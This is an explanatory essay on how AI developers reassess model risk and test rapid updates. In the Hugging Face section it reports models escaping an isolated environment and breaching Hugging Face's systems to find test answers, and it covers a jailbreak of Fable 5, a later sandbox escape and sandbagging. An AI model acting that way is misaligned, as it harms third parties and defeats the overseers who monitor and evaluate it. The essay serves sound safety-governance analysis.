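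Several independent reports can reach that level together, but posts that repeat the same screenshot count as one report. Two independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, have a combined ratio of 16, which raises the probability from 5 per cent to about 46 per cent.

### False and exaggerated reports

Even a small risk of forgery greatly weakens a report. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a genuine demonstration of dangerous hacking will emerge within a year if Heron is above the threshold. If Heron is below it, there is a 2 per cent chance that a fluke or a misleading setup will produce something similar. The ratio is 20. Now add a 10 per cent chance, in either case, that someone produces a convincing fake:

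- If Heron is above the threshold, the chance of seeing at least one such report is 1 − (0.60 × 0.90), or 46 per cent.
- If it is below, the chance is 1 − (0.98 × 0.90), or about 12 per cent.

The ratio falls from 20 to about 4, so a report that would have raised the estimate to 51 per cent now raises it to only 17 per cent.

The developer should usually start by trying to reproduce the result. If the reported prompts work on its own copy of the model, it can rule out a fake and restore the higher ratio. A failed attempt is less informative, because a model's answers vary and the person who reported the problem may have left out a step.

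A true report can still be less alarming than it sounds, so besides reproducing the result, the developer has to find out whether it gives an attacker anything new, as Anthropic tried to do in June 2026.

### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use on 9 June. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners access to Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on both.

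According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. The order restricted access by foreign nationals. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

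Anthropic then repeated the tasks in the report with less capable models. Many, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the researchers had gained access only to routine defensive work. It had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak would not let dangerous ones through.

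Comparing the model with weaker ones is a good check for exaggeration, but it covers only the tasks in the report. The same prompts might also have worked on harder tasks, where Fable 5 would do much better than Haiku. Anthropic answers that the method exposed none of the cyber skills that set Mythos 5 apart, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

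Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99 per cent of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models for the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards, and Anthropic says the center's researchers considered them extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

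This is mostly Anthropic's side of the story. White House adviser David Sacks claimed that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw, according to Axios, as cited by Agentpedia, a website that collects press reports. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

In this case, the government decided how much evidence was enough to force a retest, and it had no agreed standard to apply. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposed scale scores a jailbreak on four points:

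- how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily someone can find or learn the method.

The Amazon method would score low on the first point if Anthropic's comparison is right. A common scale would make such disputes easier to settle, but the published proposal sets no score at which a developer must repeat an assessment. It promises immediate countermeasures only for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks.

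The companies drafting the scale also have a commercial interest in keeping models available, which is a reason not to let them set that score alone. A government that acts without a published rule can take a model away from every user over a minor flaw. It would be better to agree on the score in advance and, unless the danger is immediate, have a body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation reproduce disputed reports before anyone orders a withdrawal.

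### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July with a High rating in cybersecurity. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to a hacking test. The models had been taking the test with reduced safeguards and had escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the main break-in to an unreleased research model comparable in scale to Sol. Sol's agents had a smaller part, reproducing one of the exploits and copying some private test data into a public dataset.

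Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's security monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July. The company connected it to the attack the next day and said so publicly on 21 July. It deactivated the research model and published a technical report on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an independent investigation the same day.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was, and the company restarted its cybersecurity tests after making repairs. Evidence from a developer's own staff can reopen an assessment only if it reaches someone with the authority to act on it.

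### Did OpenAI change Sol's rating?

OpenAI did not raise Sol's rating from High to Critical after the attack. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, still listed Sol as High. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company had designated Critical.

The GPT-5.6 system card didn't change on this point either. OpenAI added prompt injection results on 3 August, but in late August the card's opening summary still stated that in cybersecurity testing, Sol had been unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets.

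Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

Several outside experts thought the attack met this definition. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models ...*, quoted the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, who said the unreleased model appeared to qualify. The founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed that it did on a plain reading of the text, but he noted that "all severity levels" might require more serious flaws than the models had exploited. OpenAI did not directly answer Nolan's questions about the rating.

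Sol could reasonably stay at High, because reproducing an exploit takes less skill than discovering it, and a minor part in one break-in does not show that a model can attack many hardened systems. The case for rating the research model Critical is stronger, because its agents found unknown flaws and combined them without human direction. People could still disagree about how well defended the targets were.

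OpenAI has not explained either judgement in much detail. In July it promised to take its findings to the Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework. Neither its August summary nor *Path to Astra* compares the attack with the definition of Critical.

OpenAI did retest Sol's behaviour, using the hardest tasks from the July test and giving the model a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did. The July system card had already reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond users' intentions in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

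OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could make attacks on infrastructure during the hacking test more than 100 times less likely, so the 56 per cent figure is not an estimate of what Sol does for customers. A judgement about Sol's behaviour therefore depends heavily on those protections, and a developer that removes them for a test needs other ways to contain the model.

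OpenAI also reassessed its monitoring by replaying the July activity. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the replay, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was a fairly easy test because the engineers who improved the system already knew what had happened.

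On 20 September, a model in training got past a network restriction and reached the internet. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### The dispute over "long-range autonomy"

The July attack also revived an argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, which in February became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI's framework required extra protections against misaligned behaviour when the company used such a model widely internally. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated.

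After the attack, the founder of the Midas Project told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. The agents had operated for days, which is strong evidence of long-range autonomy in the research model and weaker evidence of it in Sol. It does not show that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model that the company has not linked to the attack.

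OpenAI's argument in February relied on the model lacking an ability that later models were likely to gain. A developer that makes such an argument should define the ability in measurable terms and test each new model for it. Otherwise, an incident may provide the first clear evidence that the argument no longer holds.

OpenAI has since made the definition less important. It now monitors the reasoning of any model at Sol's level or above, whether or not the model has shown long-range autonomy, during all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

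### What a developer can do when a reassessment goes badly

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of response for a model that the developer still controls:

- block particular users, or allow only approved ones;
- limit how often people can use the model;
- restrict its features, for example by filtering answers or switching off fine-tuning;
- prohibit certain uses, or cut the model off from some tools;
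- shut it down, which can mean anything from taking it off the market to destroying it.

A developer can combine these measures to address a specific danger. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts customers can send each hour. This makes agent software built by outsiders far more useful, and journalists later discover that people are using it to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance for safety-critical work, such as emergency services.

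The company in this example can respond narrowly because it already has a list of approved customers. Anthropic had no comparable way to sort Fable 5's users by nationality, so an order aimed at some of them led to a shutdown for everyone. Mythos 5, which had far fewer users, came back five days before Fable 5, when the government approved access for a set of US organisations on 26 June.

Suddenly withdrawing a model can itself cause harm. In *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*, the law firm Steptoe used the Fable 5 case to warn firms against relying on a single model for critical work. O'Brien and colleagues say that in some industries, a shutdown could cause serious economic damage or even deaths. They recommend that developers arrange fallback systems with customers and reserve the right in their contracts to impose restrictions.

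These costs make developers more reluctant to withdraw a model as more customers come to depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before either had many dependent users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that regulation, industry standards or financial incentives may be needed to make companies act later, when more customers depend on the model.

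Going back to an earlier version is less disruptive, but it only helps if that version doesn't have the same problem. The developer may have to withdraw several versions while it checks them. It should also decide beforehand what evidence would justify restoring access. One possibility in the paper is to keep the model off the market until an independent reviewer approves its return.

These responses are of little use once a developer has published a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The developer can issue a warning and stop offering the download, but, as with gpt-oss, it cannot take back the copies people already have. The same is true if someone steals a closed model's weights and publishes them.

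Open weights can also undermine the assessment of another company's model. In the paper's second invented case, people use a leaked model to develop attacks on the filters of a more capable hosted model. The hosted model's developer cannot repair the filters fast enough, so it withdraws the model completely. The developer then gets a copy of the leaked model, trains its defences against it and tests them before restoring service.

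## How can each release be tested when releases come every few weeks?

A developer that reopens an assessment may release another model before finishing it. The EU code gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as an appropriate time for most kinds of evaluation. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 six days after that.

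To test each of these models in its final form for four weeks, Anthropic would have had to start on Opus 5.5 by 25 August, a week before Fable 5.1 came out, and on Sonnet 5.5 by 31 August. If a company released a model every three weeks for a year, one team testing them in turn for four weeks each would need about 340 business days, but a year has only about 250.

Release dates don't show how long a company tested a model, because it can run several evaluations at once or start testing before training ends. But the version it tests early may be weaker than the one it releases, as with the two versions of Claude Mythos Preview.

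### How much time do testers get?

Shortly before OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, news reports claimed that the company had greatly shortened its safety testing since GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes Johannes Heidecke, an OpenAI safety leader, as replying that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". Automation saves time on tests that a computer can run and mark, but it can't speed up a laboratory study with human volunteers.

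Outside evaluators often have even less time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) found that they typically get days rather than weeks. AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and repeat any that give a surprising result. A rushed evaluation can therefore miss a dangerous skill or mistake a fluke for one.

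Finding evaluators also takes time. The Future of Life Institute (2025) notes that the code exempts a company from outside testing if it cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code's example of a reasonable effort is a public call open for 20 business days. A company that issued a new call for each release and then allowed 20 business days for testing would need eight weeks. A standing agreement with several evaluators would save most of the four weeks spent on the call.

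An update may not need four weeks, though. The code takes into account how new the test method is, and evaluators who tested the previous version already have working tests. They could spend a week running those tests and looking for new problems, which is more useful than spending it building tests from scratch.

A company can also release models less often. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

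### Start with the cheapest tests

Most developers reserve their slowest tests for the models most likely to need them. They begin with general benchmarks, which show whether a new version is better at skills such as reasoning and programming. They then run automated tests for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws. If the results are worrying or unclear, experts examine the model by hand, and researchers may run trials to see how much it helps people with such tasks.

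Google compares a new version with the last fully assessed one in what it calls a "material capability change assessment". This covers the first step and sometimes also the second, using shortened threat tests. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close it is to the capability threshold, with help from outside experts where necessary, and prepares a response.

That response is usually to add safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the capability threshold, it may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense when a test has become too easy to give a useful warning. But the next version can then score higher before anyone has to look at it closely, so Google should move the alert threshold only on evidence from a different, harder test.

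OpenAI calls its automated tests "scalable evaluations". Each has an indicative threshold, a score that the company chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert red-teaming, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. If no score reaches its indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action.

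Google's general benchmarks may miss a gain in one dangerous skill, and its policy does not require the shortened threat tests for every new version. OpenAI tests the dangerous skills directly, but only in releases that its framework covers. For a model below the High level, OpenAI also presumes that versions it makes by fine-tuning, compression or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the original) ordinarily need no further safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. A light test would be an easy way to look for signs of such a gain.

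OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how quickly the early steps can work. OpenAI says it concluded on 6 August 2026, from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model before release. The early result was enough to justify precautions but did not settle the rating. The Critical rating followed nearly four weeks later.

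Testing in steps reduces the number of full assessments a developer must run, but it risks missing material changes. Suppose 10 out of 100 updates are material changes and the other 90 are harmless. If a light test catches 80 per cent of the material changes and gives a false alarm on 5 per cent of the harmless updates, the developer would run about 12 or 13 full assessments instead of 100, but would miss two material changes.

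The developer won't know that the test misses 20 per cent unless it checks. OpenAI's framework describes periodic deep dives that validate its automated tests. These would be most informative on randomly chosen versions that passed. Even then, evidence builds up slowly. If ten such checks found no material change, the true share of passing versions with one could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

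### How large a change can a light test detect?

Software engineers rerun old tests after every change to a program, a practice called regression testing. An ordinary program usually gives the same output each time, so one failed test can reveal a fault. A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next even if the model hasn't changed, so its developer needs enough results to tell a real difference from chance.

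If a developer runs the same number of tasks on each version and treats the two sets of results as unrelated, the smallest rise it can reliably detect is roughly:

detectable rise ≈ (1.645 + 0.84) × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

Here p₁ is the old version's success rate, p₂ is the new version's, and n is the number of tasks per version. The figure 1.645 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when nothing has changed, and 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise from p₁ to p₂, known as 80 per cent power.

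With 200 tasks and an old success rate of 50 per cent, the developer can detect a rise of about 12 percentage points or more. To detect a rise of 5 points, it would need about 1,230 tasks per version. Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many tasks.

| Tasks per version | Rise with an 80% chance of detection | Rise that equal scores cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 26 points | 18 points |
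| 200 | 12 points | 8 points |
| 500 | 8 points | 5 points |
| 1,230 | 5 points | 3 points |
| 3,430 | 3 points | 2 points |

Heron solved 9 of its 40 break-in tasks in January. By the same formula, its true ability would have to rise to about 19 out of 40 before the test had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. The warning level is 20, so a developer that waited for a statistically significant result would have almost no margin left before Heron reached it.

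Realistic tests often have even fewer attempts. One version of Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the other in 6 of 10. Randomly dividing the nine successes and eleven failures into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this large by chance about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37).

The versions may still have differed in capability. If their true success rates were 30 and 60 per cent, a one-sided form of the test, which looks only for a rise, would detect the difference in about one out of four such experiments. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would take roughly 31 attempts per version. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could use 3.1 billion tokens per version.

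Rare misbehaviour is harder still to measure. Heron went beyond its instructions twice in 1,000 office tasks. If an updated version did so six times in 1,000, the observed rate would have tripled. But even if the true rate were unchanged, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided towards the new version about 14 per cent of the time. To reliably detect a true rise from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent, the developer would need around 3,100 tasks per version.

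The usual settings also reflect the priorities of scientific research, where announcing a false discovery is often worse than missing a real one. A developer looking for danger might prefer a false alarm to a missed danger. It could swap the two error rates, accepting false alarms on 20 per cent of harmless updates in order to miss only 5 per cent of the updates that raised the score by 12 points. The swap requires no extra tasks, and with 200 tasks it would lower the rise that sets off an alarm from about 8 points to about 4.

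The EU code lists large samples and measured statistical power among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. Light tests don't have to meet that standard, but a developer that uses one to avoid a full assessment should at least work out how large a change the test could have missed.

### Who has to prove what?

An ordinary significance test assumes that nothing has changed unless there is enough evidence of a difference. A finding of "no significant difference" after an update can therefore mean that the versions are nearly identical or that the test was too small to tell. A developer could make almost any update pass by running fewer tasks.

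A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption. Medical researchers use it to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. For a model update, the developer would first choose a margin, which is the largest rise in dangerous capability that it could accept without a full assessment. It would then presume that the update exceeded the margin until the results showed otherwise:

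measured rise + 1.645 × standard error < margin

The standard error is the typical size of a chance difference between the two scores. With 200 tasks and success rates near 50 per cent, it is about 5 points. If the margin is 5 points and the two versions get the same score, the left side is 0 + 1.645 × 5, or about 8 points, which exceeds the margin, so the update fails. To pass, the update would have to score more than 3 points below the old version, whereas under the ordinary test it could score 8 points higher and still pass.

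With about 1,240 tasks per version, an update that changed nothing would have an 80 per cent chance of passing the stricter test. The stricter test gives the developer a reason to use more tasks, because using too few leads to a full assessment instead of letting the update skip one.

The main objection is that many harmless updates would fail only because the developer had too few tasks, and good tests of dangerous skills are scarce. The developer can reduce this problem by allowing a larger margin when the model is further from its threshold. For Heron, the developer might accept a rise of 5 of the 40 tasks, or 12.5 points, because Heron would still be six tasks below the warning level. But with only 40 tasks, even an unchanged score could not rule out a rise that large. If the developer had 200 similar tasks, Heron could score about 5 points higher than before and still pass.

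The code's route for "similarly safe or safer" models is close to this kind of test. Under it, companies should allow for measurement errors with a sufficiently wide safety margin, but the code gives no figure for that margin or for the minor gains they may disregard.

### Small changes that add up

As Heron's successive snapshots showed, a developer that compares each version only with the one before can miss a large cumulative change. For example, a model might solve 35 per cent of 200 hacking tasks at its full assessment, then get ten updates over a year that each add 3 points. An ordinary one-sided test flags only rises of about 8 points or more. If every measured rise is 3 points, all ten updates pass, and the model ends the year solving 65 per cent of the tasks.

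If the developer instead compares every update with the reference version, the measured rise is 3 points after the first update, 6 after the second and 9 after the third, and the 9-point rise sets off the alarm. Real scores would vary by chance, so the table gives the probability of an alarm at each stage.

| Update | True success rate | Rise since reference version | Chance of alarm against reference version |
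|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 3 points | 15% |
| 2 | 41% | 6 points | 34% |
| 3 | 44% | 9 points | 58% |
| 4 | 47% | 12 points | 79% |
| 5 | 50% | 15 points | 92% |
| 10 | 65% | 30 points | Over 99% |

If each update were compared with its immediate predecessor, it would have about a 15 per cent chance of causing an alarm, and that chance would never grow. An alarm or two during the year would be likely, but a busy team could easily dismiss them as bad luck, because a harmless update also has a 5 per cent chance of causing one.

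A non-inferiority test has the same weakness if the developer allows a new margin for every update. Ten updates could each stay within a 5-point margin and together raise the score by more than 40 points. The margin should therefore apply to the total change since the last full assessment. Aircraft and medical device regulators also have rules for small changes that accumulate.

Fixed thresholds, such as OpenAI's indicative thresholds, also catch drift because they stay the same when a new version comes out. However, they don't show how fast a model is approaching them, and a score just below a threshold is less reassuring than it looks because it depends partly on which tasks were chosen. If Heron solved 18 of 40 tasks, it could plausibly have solved 23 in a different set of equally hard tasks.

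The developer has to keep the reference version available so that it can compare later versions with it. When the developer improves its harness or adds new tasks, it can then rerun both versions, so that it doesn't mistake the effect of a better test for an improvement in the model. It makes sense to test the reference version more heavily than any update, because every later comparison depends on its score. Charnock and colleagues recommend that outside evaluators also keep access to a model after newer ones replace it, so that they can repeat earlier results.

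### Getting more from the same tasks

The developer can give both versions the same tasks, which the calculations so far did not take into account. Tasks that are easy for both versions or too hard for either don't help determine which is better, so a paired comparison uses only the tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't.

For example, the old version of a model solves 100 of 200 tasks and the new one solves 112. If the two scores are treated as unrelated results, chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 11 per cent of the time. Comparing the versions task by task gives stronger evidence of improvement. Both versions solved 92 of the tasks, the old one alone solved 8, and the new one alone solved 20. If the versions were equally good, each of the 28 tasks that only one version solved would be as likely to favour the old version as the new, and the chance of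 20 or more favouring the new one would be only 1.8 per cent.

If two versions disagree on 14 per cent of tasks, as they do here, a developer who pairs the results needs about 345 tasks to detect a 5-point rise, compared with 1,230 without pairing. Pairing also helps with small tests. When a hobbyist's scaffold raised Heron's score from 9 tasks to 15, an unpaired test would have been inconclusive. But if Heron still solved the original nine and added six, the chance of all six changes being gains, with gains and losses equally likely, would be 1 in 64.

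Pairing saves less testing the more the two versions differ in which tasks they solve. It also measures the change only on these 40 tasks, which may not represent everything a hacker would try. Running each task several times makes the result steadier but doesn't widen the range of tasks.

Better access to the model can also reduce the effect of chance. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can do this with log probabilities. On a multiple-choice question, a model's chance of picking the right answer might rise from 20 to 45 per cent while its most likely answer stays wrong. Log probabilities would show this improvement even though the ordinary score stayed the same. Outsiders who must test the commercial product often can't get log probabilities, and rate limits can leave them with too few results for a reliable comparison.

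### Tests that have become too easy

If a model already solves 97 per cent of a test, no update can raise its score by more than 3 points, however much more capable the model becomes. This problem, called saturation, is acute in cybersecurity, since GPT-6 Astra solved AISI's hardest simulation in every completed run.

A test can also be too hard to show improvement. A model that solves none of 20 tasks might still have a true success rate of nearly 14 per cent, and an update could double its ability without producing any successes. Counting the steps that a model completes in a long attack, as AISI does, lets the developer compare versions before any of them completes the whole attack.

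Adaptive tests address both problems by choosing each task according to how well the AI model did on the previous one. School and university admissions tests have long worked this way. In the simplest statistical model, the information a task provides is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the AI model solves it. A task with a 50 per cent chance gives 0.25, while one with a 97 per cent chance gives 0.03, roughly a ninth as much. A short test of tasks near the AI model's limit could therefore replace a much longer one.

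But the developer needs a large collection of tasks whose difficulty it already knows, usually from trying them on many earlier models. An update with an unusual pattern of skills could make those difficulty ratings misleading. Two versions would also attempt different tasks, so the developer would lose some of the benefit of pairing. As a compromise, the developer could give every version the same core set and choose the remaining tasks adaptively.

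### Gains that a general score hides

General benchmarks add little work because developers already run them for every release, but their overall scores can hide the change that matters. For example, a general test might have 1,000 questions, including 20 about exploiting software. If a model goes from answering 5 of those 20 correctly to answering 15, and nothing else changes, its overall score rises by only one percentage point.

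An unchanged general score is a poor reason to skip the dangerous-capability tests. Running a small set of tests in each risky field on every release would be safer. The developer should also report each field separately, because a higher score in cybersecurity and a lower one in biology could cancel out in a combined score.

Separate scores bring back the problem of false alarms, because more tests mean more chances for a fluke. The developer can rule out most false alarms by repeating the affected test on fresh tasks. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of it happening twice in a row is about 1 in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). But requiring two alarms also means missing more real changes, so the second test should be larger than the first.

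### Models that recognise a test

Sandbagging means performing worse on an evaluation than in real use. A model that can tell when it is being tested might do this, which can make an improved version look worse than the previous one. Suppose an update raises a model's true success rate from 45 to 60 per cent, but the new version also recognises 30 per cent of the tasks as tests and deliberately fails them. It would score 42 per cent (0.60 × 0.70), so the developer would see a 3-point fall even though the true success rate had risen by 15 points.

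Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators who find sandbagging must either draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper limit on it. In this example, if they can identify which tasks the model recognised, they could set those aside and use the 60 per cent success rate on the others.

Charnock and colleagues note that access to a model's reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal or an apparent failure from a true limit on capability. However, a model may not write down its intentions, so OpenAI evaluates "monitorability" during training and again before release. This is how reliably a monitor can spot mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

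A light test should check monitorability, because an update could make a model's reasoning less informative without changing its scores, and the developer would then have less reason to trust those scores. The developer could also train a copy of the model on tasks similar to those in the test, since a model that is holding back may improve suddenly after a little training. This takes more resources than an automated test, so it may belong in the next tier.

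A later version may also score higher because its training data included test tasks or their solutions. Keeping tasks private and regularly replacing some of them reduces this risk. The developer can measure the remaining effect by running the old and new versions on tasks that nobody used before either was trained. If the new version's advantage disappears on those tasks, it probably came from memorization.

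### Using models as testers

Developers can use AI models to write new tasks, attack a model's safeguards and grade its answers, so they can search for problems between releases. OpenAI already does something similar to test containment. Teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, escape their security boundaries or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

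This kind of search is useful for light tests because it isn't limited to a fixed list. It might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy before launch if a model had been instructed to hold thousands of varied conversations with each new version and report whatever had changed most from the reference version.

An automated tester can fail in ways that are hard to see. If the developer updates the model that grades the answers, scores may change even though the tested model hasn't, so the same grader should score both versions of the tested model. A tester from the same family as the tested model may also miss errors it would make itself, or grade too leniently. People should check a sample of the grades, including some from tests that found nothing wrong.

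### One analysis for several models

When a company releases related models close together, it can analyse them as a group. The EU code allows one Model Report for several models if the risk work on one cannot be understood without the risk work on the others. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 covers all three models in that family.

A company can then focus its most expensive tests on the most capable member. If that model is safely below a threshold, and automated tests in the relevant field give good evidence that the others are no more capable, the company has little reason to repeat a human trial on each. A company planning two releases six days apart, like those of Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, could save several weeks this way.

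Each model in the family still needs its own tests of safeguards, including refusals and behaviour, because a smaller model may refuse less reliably than a larger one, and a cheaper one gives attackers more attempts for the same money. Each model also needs its own capability tests in any field where the developer gave it special training, because the model with the best general scores may not be the best at hacking.

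Charnock and colleagues suggest dividing outside evaluators' effort in a similar way. For a minor update, they think it might be enough for evaluators to send requests to the model and read its answers. For a significant jump in capability, evaluators would need some access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about how the company built and tested it. Evaluators would get the fullest access for a step change, or when a release decision depends on their results.

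Testing minor updates less would let evaluators spend their limited time on the updates that matter most, but someone has to decide beforehand which updates are minor. If the developer decides alone, it also determines how thoroughly outsiders can check that decision. Evaluators could instead run the paired comparison with the reference version themselves, which would take a day or two for automated tasks, and get deeper access whenever the result did not rule out a material change.

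## What do developers publish when they update a model?

Outsiders can judge whether an update was minor only if they know what changed and which tests the developer repeated. They depend on the developer's own documents for this, and these vary a great deal. OpenAI, for example, published three different kinds of document for its GPT-6 family within six weeks. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, covers an update to two existing models. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) introduced GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November.

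### From a full card to a brief note

A new system card is usually the most informative document a developer publishes about an updated model. The GPT-6.2 card covers safeguards, the model's use inside OpenAI, and dangerous capabilities in all three fields the company tracks. Anthropic publishes a card with every model release, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. But the developer may not have repeated every test for a new card. Anthropic may skip expensive work, such as uplift trials, for a model that does not advance the frontier.

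An addendum gives results for the new version and relies on an older card for background. Terra's addendum has its own results for refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection, and for behaviour such as ignoring warnings. Readers may still need the Astra card to follow the full argument for releasing Terra.

A developer can also add to the existing system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained six dated change log entries within a month of publication. One announced an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. Dots change the systems around Astra rather than its weights. Several company policies cover such changes only by implication, so OpenAI's record is useful. However, someone who read the card on release day would have to check it again to learn of the change.

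Developers write release notes mainly for customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* opens with the model's price and its gains over GPT-6 Sol, and covers safe deployment further down.

A periodic risk report covers a company's models together, so it can record a change in the estimated risk even when no model has changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, described the alignment risk of Claude Fable 5, the company's most capable general-access model, as very low. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low rather than very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which it had discussed in its August Risk Report. That report covered Anthropic's models only as of 15 July, so a reader interested in Fable 5.1 needs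 both the report and that model's system card.

Developers can keep an updated web page of their current models' scores on a standard set of tests. OpenAI launched one, the Safety Evaluations Hub, in May 2025, with results on refusals, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicting instructions. Such a page is good for spotting a decline in refusals, but OpenAI's hub did not cover dangerous capabilities.

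Developers sometimes publish very little about an update. OpenAI mentioned the GPT-4o update that it later withdrew in its release notes, but has since acknowledged that the notes did not contain enough information. It released GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing separate safety results for that model.

### The 2025 disputes

Missing documents led to three public disputes in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its model card about three weeks later. Google said that the first release was experimental and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the public could already use the model, and that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to report on significant new public models. The critics had the better argument, because calling a model experimental may warn customers that it could change but does not reduce the harm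 someone could do with it.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. This explanation has some logic, since OpenAI published a card for the more capable o3, which it released the same week. If o3 was below a capability threshold, GPT-4.1 probably was too. But critics pointed out that GPT-4.1 was better at programming than GPT-4o, and that a system card is often the public's only account of how a company tested a model.

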